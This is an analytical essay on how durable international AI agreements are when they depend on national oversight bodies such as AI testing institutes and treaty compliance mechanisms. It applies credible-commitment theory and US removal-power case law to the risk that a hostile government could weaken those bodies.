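# The durability of international AI agreements that depend on independent domestic oversight bodies

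## How an AI agreement comes to depend on a national oversight body

International AI agreements are promises between governments about how they, and the companies on their territory, will build, test and use artificial intelligence. In some older fields, an international organisation checks such promises with its own staff, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it sends inspectors into nuclear plants. No organisation does this for AI. Instead, each government promises that its own oversight body will do the checking, and the other governments rely on what that body finds. An oversight body may be a regulator, a review board, a tribunal or a testing institute.

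An oversight body is vulnerable because it belongs to the country whose promise it checks and depends on that country's laws and funding. If a new president or prime minister sees it as an obstacle, the foreign parties to the agreement may have little say in what happens next. Lawyers and political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Some think the body's independence is what makes the promise credible, while others expect any such body to give way once a determined government puts pressure on it. AI agreements are too new to have settled the question, and most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields such as data protection.

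### From promise to reliance

Suppose country A promises its partners that no company will release a very capable AI model from its territory until somebody has tested whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A private company holds the model, so A's government gives the job to a testing institute. The institute's staff get access from the company, try to draw dangerous knowledge out of the model, and write up what they find. Country B receives a summary. B's ministers then act on it, for example by letting B's hospitals and banks use the model without testing it again, or by keeping strict rules on B's own developers because A appears to be keeping its promise.

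B could in principle test the model itself, but only after release, when A has already kept or broken its promise. Before release, the model sits on the company's servers. The company has commercial reasons to keep foreign officials away from it, and A's government may have security reasons. Much of what B would want to know, such as what engineers noticed during training or how the company uses the model internally, leaves no trace outside the company. B can hire good experts, but it lacks the access they would need.

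The value of A's report to B therefore depends on whether the institute would have reported a breach. Suppose B's officials think there is a 10% chance that a given model breaches the agreed limit, and that the institute never raises a false alarm. If the institute catches and reports nine breaches in ten, a clean report lowers B's estimate to about 1%. If the institute reports only two in ten because it fears dismissal, a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 8%. The two reports could be worded identically, and B cannot assess the model itself, so it has to assess the institute's circumstances.

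In other agreements, the government makes a promise about its own conduct, such as how its police use facial recognition. The oversight body then checks the executive (the president or government of the day and the departments under it), which also funds the body. While a company that dislikes a finding can lobby or sue, a ministry may be able to reorganise the body that made it.

### Executive hostility and the five parts of independence

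Executive hostility means that an executive dismisses, directs, defunds, silences or abolishes an oversight body. Disagreement alone does not count, even when a minister publicly calls a finding wrong. Budget cuts are harder to classify, because a government that cuts every agency's budget by a tenth will also cut its AI testers' budget.

It helps to divide the independence that protects a body against such acts into five parts, because a body can have a good deal of one and none of another. The parts are appointment, removal, direction, funding and freedom to publish.

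Appointment covers who chooses the body's leaders, how long they serve, and whether anyone must fill a vacancy. Vacancies matter because many boards need a minimum number of members, called a quorum, to act. An executive can stop such a board without dismissing anyone by leaving enough seats empty.

Lawyers argue most about the rules for removing officials. For-cause removal protection lets the executive dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty, while removal at will allows dismissal for any reason or none. The US Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, concerns this difference.

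Direction is the power to tell the body what to examine, what to drop or what to conclude. A body free of direction in its task has functional independence, even if it sits inside a government department. This arrangement is common in European administrative practice and fairly workable when relations are friendly. However, if a minister can dismiss the body's officials, they will usually do what the minister wants without being told.

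An oversight body's resources include staff and equipment as well as its budget. These matter more in AI than in most fields, because testing a leading model requires a lot of computing power and engineers whom AI companies pay very well. A testing institute that cannot hire can fall behind within a year, even if it keeps its statute, its director and its full legal powers.

Freedom to publish means that the body may release its findings without approval from higher authorities. It may be the most important of the five to the foreign partner, because published findings are often the only part of the process the partner sees. It is also the easiest for an executive to restrict without appearing to interfere. Reports on whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks contain material that any government might reasonably classify, and an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction was made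 for security or for political convenience.

### Three senses of durability

An agreement can "last" in different senses. Formal survival means its text is still in force. Working oversight means the body it relies on still has the members, powers and money to do its task. Continued reliance means the other parties still act as if the government were keeping its commitment.

In practice, the oversight behind an agreement usually fails before the agreement formally ends or the other country stops relying on it. An executive that has emptied a testing institute has no particular reason to renounce the agreement that rests on it, because renouncing it would attract attention and lose goodwill, while an unenforced agreement imposes no burden. Reliance can also continue long after oversight stops working. Suppose country B's hospitals have already bought a model, and its ministers have no substitute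 for the reports from country A's institute. B may go on accepting those reports after the institute has lost the people who could write good ones. But if A's president starts to insult the institute, B may stop trusting it even though it still works well.

An agreement that is still in force and still trusted abroad, but whose mechanisms no longer work, is arguably worse than one that has openly collapsed. After an open collapse, B's ministers at least know that they have to find another way of protecting themselves. A claim that an agreement "survived" a hostile government is therefore of little use unless it is clear whether the agreement stayed in force, kept working or kept the trust of other countries.

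### The Framework Convention on AI

The most developed example in the AI field is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty about the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Non-European states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, also took part in the negotiations.

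Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate one or more "effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance with the treaty. Each Party must also ensure that these bodies act "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources for the task. Of the five parts of independence, these requirements cover direction and money. The article does not specify who appoints the heads of these bodies, on what grounds an executive may remove them, or whether the bodies may publish their findings. A government could appoint a loyal party member to head its oversight body, someone who can be dismissed at will and is forbidden to speak to the press, without breaking any specific rule in the article. Other Parties could still object that such a body does not act independently, but they would be relying on a general standard.

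The official commentary, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), loosens the standard further. Under paragraph 142, the bodies should be functionally independent from the relevant actors in the executive and the legislature, which means "a sufficient degree of distance" from them. The paragraph allows, for example, oversight functions embedded within particular government bodies that assess or supervise AI systems. So a unit inside an interior ministry could presumably oversee police AI, provided it kept some distance from the officials who buy and run the systems. Paragraph 141 also expressly leaves governments free to give the job to an existing body, such as a data protection authority.

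There is a reasonable case for this loose wording, which the commentary presents as a way to accommodate the negotiating states' very different legal systems. Requiring for-cause removal protection would have conflicted with the constitutional arguments of at least one important participant, and would probably have led some states not to sign. The treaty also makes Article 26 firmer by permitting no reservations except one for federal states, so a government cannot join and opt out of the oversight article.

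The limits on scope matter at least as much for the most advanced models. Under Article 3, a Party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The hypothetical promise about testing for biological weapons before release would therefore be mostly outside the remit of the Article 26 bodies. For unreleased systems, Article 25 still imposes a softer duty to exchange information, as appropriate, including on risks that have arisen in research.

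The arrangement is looser still for companies. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each Party declares how it will address the risks, and may amend that declaration at any time. Stoyanova's analysis of the treaty's obligations, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this difference in treatment to the treaty's origin as a Council of Europe negotiation. A hostile executive could use the right to amend to weaken its commitments without leaving the treaty. The declarations already differ. Norway has undertaken to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", and the EU will work through its AI Act. The EU's approach is the most durable of the three because no single member government can repeal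 the AI Act.

If a Party's executive undermined its oversight body, the other Parties would learn of it officially through the reports that Article 24 requires, the first within two years of joining and later ones "periodically". The government files the report, so the same executive that undermined the body would write it. The report must explain how the Party applies the treaty to public authorities and private actors, but it need not cover the condition of the oversight body under Article 26. The Conference of the Parties, the assembly of member governments that receives the reports, can set their format and might well add the question. However, it adopts its rules of procedure by consensus, and the executive in question would have a seat.

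If the other Parties objected, Article 29 would require them to seek a settlement through negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice". They could bring the matter to the Conference of the Parties only by mutual consent, and its help would be consultative and non-binding. No court has automatic jurisdiction, and the treaty provides no penalty. The others also could not tighten Article 26 on their own, because an amendment enters into force only after every Party has accepted it.

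The executive could also leave the treaty. Under Article 35, any Party may denounce it at any time by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so if the treaty were in force, a notice received on 10 December 2026 would end a country's obligations on 1 April 2027. A state may leave the European Convention on Human Rights only after five years as a party and with six months' notice. The shorter period doesn't reflect a particular concern about AI, since the treaty's final articles mostly follow the Council of Europe's standard clauses. Still, it gives foreign partners very little time to replace the oversight they are about to lose. A hostile executive would probably keep the country in the treaty formally, though, because staying exposes it to so little.

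All of this remains hypothetical because the treaty is not yet in force, contrary to some descriptions. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and one ratification (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The count was the same in September, when the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) described the EU as the first Party, and no report of another ratification had appeared by early December.

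The EU's ratification is one of the five the treaty needs, but it does not count toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. None of the EU's member states has signed separately, so the three must come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, or from new signatories. Even if the last missing ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until April 2027, and its first Parties would not have to report until April 2029. The United States signed on the day the treaty opened for signature in 2024. Until it ratifies, the general law of treaties requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

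### The testing institutes and their memoranda

Governments have mostly dealt with the most advanced models through testing institutes rather than treaties. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which affirmed the importance of coordination in the field. An International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as its first members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

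Membership in the network creates no legal duties. The institutes compare methods and run joint testing exercises, and a government that closed its institute would break no rule of the network. The Seoul text is a statement of *intent*, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* likewise announces the two governments' "intent to advance collaboration", including between their institutes. The British government's website now carries the Seoul statement under a banner attributing it to the Sunak government, which lost office in early July 2024, less than two months after publishing it. The banner is routine and has no legal effect, but it shows that the promise was made by that particular government.

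The memorandum of understanding that Britain and the United States signed on 1 April 2024 comes closest to an agreement under which each government relies on the other's oversight body. The two governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would develop tests together, carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and exchange staff. The memorandum is a political commitment and is not legally binding, but in November and December 2024 the institutes published joint evaluations of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which they had tested before release. Each side could see the other's methods at first hand, so it did not have to rely on trust alone.

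Both institutes have been renamed since entering the memorandum. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the Commerce Department. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at a security conference in Munich and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He was entitled to change the institute's remit in a speech because no law prevented it.

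The British institute began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without an Act of Parliament to establish it. Ministers set its direction, and the department funds it from its own budget and sets the terms on which its leaders hold their posts. It has published a great deal, but has no statutory right to do so. It also began without the power to compel companies to hand over models; the companies agreed to give it access. A statute could change this. British governments have talked about AI legislation for some time, but in July 2025 a government minister wrote that ministers continued "to refine our proposals" (Twycross, 2025).

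On the five-part test, one of the best-known AI testing bodies in the world has almost no formal independence. It has had the goodwill of successive governments and a technical reputation that would make closing it embarrassing. These may give it considerable protection, but the goodwill would disappear if the executive became hostile, and foreign partners who rely on the institute's findings have no legal right to keep it open.

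### The Paris Call

The newest instrument is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration without legal force. It came out of a meeting of political leaders and AI executives that President Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. Seven weeks earlier, leaders of more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France did not sign that appeal.

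National oversight bodies are central to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The full version on Government.nl commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. It adds "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Because the text requires independence only of the outside evaluators and not of the authorities, a signatory could put its AI oversight directly under the president's office and still comply.

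The Call goes further than the treaty on publication. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they carried this out, foreign partners would have far more information than a summary from one institute. However, the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive, and in most countries that will be the executive. The commitments on sharing information about serious incidents are weaker still, since signatories only recognise "the value of" better arrangements and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

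There is some doubt about who signed the Paris Call and what they signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch page, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Late endorsements would explain the additions, since the Canadian page describes the statement as open to new ones, but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI appears on the Canadian list and not the Dutch one. The French and Dutch versions give the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, while the Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission may be a drafting slip, but verification is the priority that matters most to a government deciding whether it can trust another's reports. The Call also names no depositary,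 the official who keeps a treaty's authoritative text and list of parties.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. It contains no common risk limits or deadlines, so an oversight body would have trouble identifying what a government had breached.

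### Which of these agreements bind anyone

The table sets the four instruments side by side as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding force | National body | Legal basis of the body | Who can dismiss its head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Binding once in force; one of five ratifications so far | One or more bodies that each Party designates | Each Party chooses; a unit inside a ministry can qualify | National law decides; the treaty has no rule |
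| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2024) | None | Each member's institute or office | Varies by member | Varies; often the parent department |
| UK–US testing memorandum (2024) | None | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Offices set up inside government departments | The parent department on each side |
| Paris Call (2026) | None | "Competent national authorities", without names | Each signatory's own law | National law decides; the Call has no rule |

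Very few international AI agreements bind anyone yet, and none of the four in the table does. The Council of Europe calls its Convention the first legally binding AI treaty, but it needs four more ratifications to take effect. The EU's AI Act does bind 27 countries, but it is the legislation of a union that can take disobedient members to its own courts, so it is a poor guide to what would happen between, say, the United States and Japan. More worrying, as the last column of the table shows, none of the four instruments contains any commitment between governments about who may dismiss the head of an oversight body, or why.

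## The view that independent bodies make international promises believable

Economists and political scientists who study delegation would regard the lack of any such commitment as a serious defect. In their view, a government gives power to a body it cannot easily control because investors and foreign governments would otherwise doubt the government's promises. Giving up that power creates a credible commitment, meaning a promise others can believe because breaking it would leave the government worse off than keeping it. The theory grew out of work on inflation, royal debts and telephone companies, not AI, but its reasoning fits country A's testing promise quite closely.

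### Promises a government will later want to break

The central idea comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a well-informed, well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by tying itself to a rule. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, the government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly, but afterwards everyone else would be better off if they were free to copy it.

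Two periods are enough to show the mathematics. Let x₁ be what citizens do in the first period, π₂ the government's policy in the second, and S the welfare of society. Citizens look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. A government that fixes π₂ in advance counts both its direct effect on S and its indirect effect through x₁. Once the second period arrives, x₁ can no longer change, so a government still free to choose π₂ counts only the direct effect. The two choices of π₂ are the same only if the indirect effect is zero, either because citizens ignore future policy or because their reaction to it doesn't affect S.

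Country A's promise has the same structure. A wants B to keep strict rules on B's developers, and offers to test its own developers' models in return. Some months later, A's leading company has a model ready, a foreign rival is about to launch, and the testing institute wants six more weeks. B has already restrained its developers, so A can waive the test and still benefit from B's restraint. B's ministers can foresee this, and may never impose the strict rules.

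Kydland and Prescott proposed rules, with no independent body to apply them. The rules would be simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. This approach suits a simple promise, such as a fixed growth rate for the money supply, but is a poor fit for AI testing, because nobody can be certain that a test for dangerous capabilities written today will be adequate in two years. Somebody therefore has to judge which tests are adequate, and B will want to know who that is.

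### Why reputation may not be enough

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the fear of losing future partners often fails to make a government keep its promises. Its evidence comes from seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings were always short of money and had strong reason to build a reputation for repaying loans. Yet in 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%, paid the interest and then refused to return the principal. For several years the lenders got no interest either, and they were not repaid until 1628. The Crown also dismissed judges who ruled against it, including two chief justices. North and Weingast argue that a ruler whose survival is at stake, typically in a war, cares little about the terms on which he can borrow in ten years' time.

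In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took away much of the Crown's freedom to break its promises. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament earmarked taxes to pay the interest on new loans. Judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses voted to remove them, an early form of for-cause removal protection. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Yet the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders presumably offered far more money at lower rates because they had come to trust the government.

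Applying this example to an AI testing institute requires care. Secure tenure for judges was one reform among many, and the figures cannot separate its effect from that of the earmarked taxes or the new Bank of England. Extra veto points also do not always add credibility. Their effect depends on the structure of party interests and coalitions, according to *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, which compares eighteenth-century England and France. England's lenders had an advantage because Parliament represented people with wealth, whereas B's ministers have no seats in A's legislature.

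### Delegation as a way to convince foreigners

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, extended the argument to modern regulators. He thought European politicians had begun to give away powers they used to guard mainly to make their policies credible. Elected politicians hold office for a few years and cannot bind the next majority, so anyone who relies on their policies risks a reversal at each election. The need for expertise could not fully explain the change, he argued, because legislatures write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts when they need them.

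Majone pointed out that a government whose own people do not believe it can still force them to comply, with some difficulty, but it usually has to persuade foreign governments to rely on it because it cannot force them. He also explained why an agreement between governments may not persuade anyone. If several countries agree to fine polluters heavily, each country's regulator will be tempted to go easy on domestic firms, and the other countries will struggle to tell leniency from ordinary discretion. An institute that tests its own country's AI companies faces the same temptation.

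Majone preferred to have pollution regulated by the European Commission, which answers to no single government. An independent national body is a second-best substitute, and outside the EU it is the only substitute AI agreements have.

The European Central Bank is the clearest example in Majone's (2000) *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* of a body that politicians cannot easily interfere with. Majone pointed out that a treaty guarantees its independence, and that with minor exceptions the member states can change its status only unanimously, whereas a parliamentary majority could have changed the law that protected Germany's Bundesbank. He did not think every agency needed this much protection, and he accepted that politicians must sometimes overrule experts when an issue has broad social consequences. But he thought the procedure for doing so should be politically difficult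 and should make the interference obvious.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows what that expense does. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Let b be what a government gains by breaking its promise, for instance by letting a favoured company skip a test. Its partners then stop cooperating, which costs it c in every later period. The government discounts the future by δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a loss of c next period weighs δc today, a loss the period after weighs δ²c, and the whole series adds up to δc/(1−δ). Finally, let k be the cost of overriding the oversight body. The government keeps its promise if

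b − k ≤ δc/(1−δ)

If b = 10, c = 2 and δ = 0.8, future cooperation is worth 8. If the minister can override the oversight body without losing anything, k = 0 and the government breaks its promise, because the gain from cheating, 10, is more than 8. If k = 3, the net gain from cheating falls to 7 and the government keeps its promise.

Suppose an election brings in a successor who cares half as much about foreign cooperation, so that c = 1. The right side drops to 4 and k has to be at least 6, so the body that restrained its founders with k = 3 would not restrain the next government. War or an economic crisis does even more damage because it lowers δ, as it did for the Stuarts. The table keeps b at 10 throughout.

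| Government | c | δ | Value of future cooperation | Smallest k that keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founders | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| A successor who values cooperation less | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| The founders in a crisis | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| The successor in a crisis | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 |

This is why a change of government is the hard case. The founders chose to make the promise, so they probably value what it brings and need little restraint, but their successors may have campaigned against it. B's ministers know this when they decide whether to cooperate with A. If they think the next election has a 40% chance of bringing in the less friendly government, they can be 60% confident in a promise backed by a body with k = 3. Raising k to 6 makes the promise hold under either government, crises aside, and may win B's cooperation today, long before anyone threatens the institute.

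The formula also assumes that partners notice the breach at once. With AI they may not, for the same reasons that let reliance continue after oversight has stopped working. If A's partners find out three periods late, the founders' loss shrinks from 8 to about 4, and even they need a k of nearly 6. An oversight body that can publish freely therefore helps in two ways, because overriding it carries a penalty and because it shortens the delay before partners find out.

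Work on AI regulation can easily leave this problem out. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license and reward private regulators of AI companies. It assumes a government with enough institutional power to make companies use those regulators. This is reasonable for studying how to keep private regulators diligent, but it rules out a government that would prefer them to be lazy.

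### What makes overriding a body costly

Several different things contribute to k, and the most familiar is the threat of a lawsuit. An official whom a statute protects can sue over a dismissal, and the government may lose, or may win only after an embarrassing year. The strength of this threat depends on the law behind it. In 1998, Majone attributed the independence of American commissioners to a 1935 Supreme Court ruling, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and courts can reconsider such rulings.

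In AI, the time it takes to repeal a law may matter more than the threat of lawsuits, because the gain from breaking a promise is often short-lived. Suppose a company wants to skip a required test so it can launch six weeks before its rival. If the law requiring the test takes a year to repeal, it protects the test fairly well, because most of the gain will be gone by the time the legislature acts. An institute that a minister can redirect in a speech does not offer this protection.

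Publicity further deters a government from interfering with the body if voters, companies or foreign partners object to what they see. Rules that require the body to give reasons for its decisions help, since a minister who overrules a reasoned finding has to explain what was wrong with it. Resignations also deter interference, especially in AI testing. Engineers who can evaluate leading models can easily find better-paid work, and a government that drives them out loses people it needs for its own security. However, B also loses its source of information when they leave.

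Concern for their standing among foreign colleagues can also help officials resist political pressure. Majone argued that regulators in an international network have a reputation to maintain with their peers, which politically motivated conduct would damage. The network of AI testing institutes could have this effect too.

The model treats k as a fixed number, which makes the theory look stronger than it is. Publicity hurts a government whose supporters like the oversight body, but a leader who won office by promising to abolish it may gain votes from a loud dismissal, making this part of k negative. An executive will also look for the method that hurts it least. If it would lose 6 by firing the director and 1 by quietly halving the computing budget, then k is 1.

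### Why the same body works in one country and fails in another

A well-designed regulator copied from abroad will not necessarily be as credible as the original. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Telephone companies are easy to exploit because they cannot move their networks once a government holds prices too low to repay the investment. They found that many different regulatory procedures worked satisfactorily, provided that something restrained arbitrary action by the administration. Where nothing did, companies would not make long-term investments.

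Levy and Spiller found that credibility can develop in unpromising places, though sometimes only with inflexible rules, and that in some countries public ownership may be the only workable arrangement. *The Institutions of Regulation* restates their main lesson by separating the detailed rules on prices and market entry from the arrangements that limit a regulator's discretion and settle disputes. The detailed rules have an effect, good or bad, only when those arrangements are in place.

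*Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) attributes the credibility of the British government's commitments to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, backed by several weak safeguards that reinforced one another. An investor with a contract could rely on that tradition, but Country B would have no such contract if Britain shut its AI Security Institute. The same country can therefore have a high k in telecommunications and a very low one in AI. The inflexible rules that made commitments credible elsewhere are also hard to apply to a technology that changes every few months.

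### Tying a successor's hands by treaty

Another way to raise k is to move the promise to a level of government the executive does not control. American cities regulated their own utilities in the nineteenth century, and investors feared that a city council would cut prices once the pipes were laid. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states set up utility commissions. Majone cited economic historians who explain the commissions as a remedy for the cities' inability to commit themselves.

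A treaty can do the same for a whole country. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, asked why any government would help create an international court whose purpose is to overrule it. He examined the negotiation of the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950 and found that newly established democracies were the main supporters of binding obligations. Long-established democracies joined dictatorships in opposing these obligations, though they willingly supported declarations. This contradicts the two main explanations scholars had offered, that powerful democracies pressed weaker states into accepting such courts or that idealists in established democracies persuaded them. Both imply that the oldest and strongest democracies should have led the way.

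Moravcsik argues that governments weigh the freedom of action they would lose to a court, which he calls the sovereignty cost, against the court's ability to make it harder for a future government to dismantle democracy. A new democracy with fascists or communists waiting in opposition has good reason to accept that loss. A secure one gains little, since it does not expect to need the protection. Statistical studies have tested this reasoning on other regional human rights systems. *Why governments cede sovereignty* infers from it that such systems should appeal to newly democratic governments and to governments with weak democratic institutions. Scholars still dispute how far Moravcsik's finding applies beyond western Europe in 1950, and some think governments join mainly to follow the example of other countries.

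If he is right, governments that fear their successors should most want binding international protection for AI oversight, while secure governments should prefer statements of intent. The Framework Convention's oversight article is loosely drafted, which is consistent with this, but the constitutional objections of some negotiating states also explain it.

The mechanism also needs outside enforcement, which the Convention lacks. Under the European human rights system, individuals can bring a case against their own government before an independent court whose judgments are legally binding. Some EU laws similarly protect national regulators, and the EU's court has enforced them. Without similar enforcement, the Convention probably adds little to k.

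### Does formal independence outlast a change of government?

If the theory is right, protected bodies should survive changes of government better than unprotected ones. The political scientist David Lewis followed the US administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% no longer existed by the end of that period. Political turnover was an important cause. Agencies with some insulation from the president lasted longer.

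Selection may explain part of that difference. Congress tends to insulate agencies that have strong supporters, who would have defended them even without the insulation. Lewis also measured something close to formal survival, so an agency that had lost its best staff still counted as surviving.

Central banks show more clearly what happens inside a surviving institution, because researchers can see when a governor leaves. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries over four decades. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the rate at which governors lost their jobs was a better guide to inflation. Cukierman and Webb later counted how often a new governor arrived within six months of a change of government, and found this much more common in developing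 countries. Both results fit Levy and Spiller's argument that a statute protects an official only where something makes the executive obey it.

These results probably overstate how safe an AI testing institute would be, even in a rich country with strong courts. When a president fires a central bank governor, the currency can fall and the government's borrowing costs can rise within hours. Firing an AI institute's director causes no such market reaction. Central banks have also had decades to gain defenders, while the oldest AI testing institutes have had about three years.

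### Independence on paper and in practice

Critics reply that the theory relies too heavily on formal arrangements, which often have little to do with how ministers treat a regulator day to day. Majone, a leading advocate of delegation, supplied some of the best evidence for this criticism. France's competition authority could not open an investigation without the government. Spain's economics minister could approve a merger without telling the competition tribunal. The first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed him to be lenient with a textile firm near the minister's constituency.

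Governments may even keep the most control where they most want to look committed. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU secondary legislation, separating powers that legislators delegated for efficiency from those they delegated for credibility. He found that statutory constraints were generally more closely associated with credibility. Some of those constraints may be harmless procedural rules, but one would expect the opposite pattern if legislators wanted an agent beyond their control, as the simple version of the theory holds.

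Defenders reasonably answer that a body can also be more independent in practice than its formal rules provide. When Majone wrote about the EU's medicines agency, it had no decision-making powers of its own, and the members of its scientific committees represented national regulators. The committees still grew more independent, because their members wanted an international reputation for good science. AI testers may well behave the same way. Majone still thought such agencies needed a legal basis, because without one nobody could be sure they would resist political pressure.

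The theory does not require perfect independence either. In the illustration, a k of 3 was enough for the founders and 6 for their less friendly successor, and a body can reach those values while its minister keeps some influence over it. Formal rules can also make interference public when they fail to prevent it. Germany's economics minister once approved a merger between Daimler-Benz and the aerospace company MBB after the Federal Cartel Office had rejected it, and other governments could see that the minister had overruled the office. The pressure on the rivers authority, by contrast, became public only as an allegation, after its head had resigned.

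## The view that such bodies cannot withstand a determined executive

Sceptics can draw a different lesson from the German merger, since the minister still got what he wanted. They argue that legal protections delay and embarrass an executive, but that a determined one will accept this and go ahead. Many American judges and lawyers add that the executive ought to prevail, because voters elect the president but not the regulator. The Supreme Court largely made this view law in the United States in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and Congress can apparently no longer protect the heads of ordinary regulatory agencies from removal at will.

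### A postmaster and a commissioner

The US Constitution sets out how a president appoints senior officials, but its only rule on removing them is impeachment. The modern law on removal begins with *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required, and Myers sued for his pay. The Court ruled for the government. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to dismiss any subordinate for whom he can no longer answer. Because the 1876 law gave the Senate a veto over dismissals, the Court did not have to decide whether Congress could instead let the president dismiss officials on his own, but only for certain reasons.

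In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason in his one-line letter. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. The justices held that the FTC exercised no executive power, because it acted like a legislature when it filled in the details of a statute and like a court when it judged companies. They concluded that Congress could therefore protect its members from being removed at will.

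Humphrey's Executor v. United States was the great legal victory for independent agencies, but it could not return Humphrey to office. He had died soon after Roosevelt dismissed him, and his executor was suing for back pay. Although Roosevelt lost the case, he had removed an opponent during an important phase of the New Deal.

The decades that followed fit the sceptics' prediction less well. Congress created dozens of agencies on the FTC's model, and more than a dozen presidents accepted them with little objection. Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission were in practice about as independent, even though its statute contains no removal protection. Perhaps no president in that period was determined enough to test the rule, or perhaps the 1935 ruling persuaded presidents that they would lose.

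### How the exception shrank

In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld for-cause removal protection for the independent counsel, an office Congress had created to investigate alleged crimes by high officials. The Court ruled seven to one that the protection was valid because it did not stop the president from doing his constitutional job. But the justices also remarked in a footnote that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. They therefore kept the result of the 1935 case but gave up its reasoning, which was that the FTC's powers were not executive.

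In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the president remove the bureau's single director only for cause. The Court still recognised an exception for expert commissions with several members, and Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by putting a commission in charge of the bureau. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) removed the same protection from the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. As Ballotpedia notes, neither ruling fully overturned the 1935 precedent.

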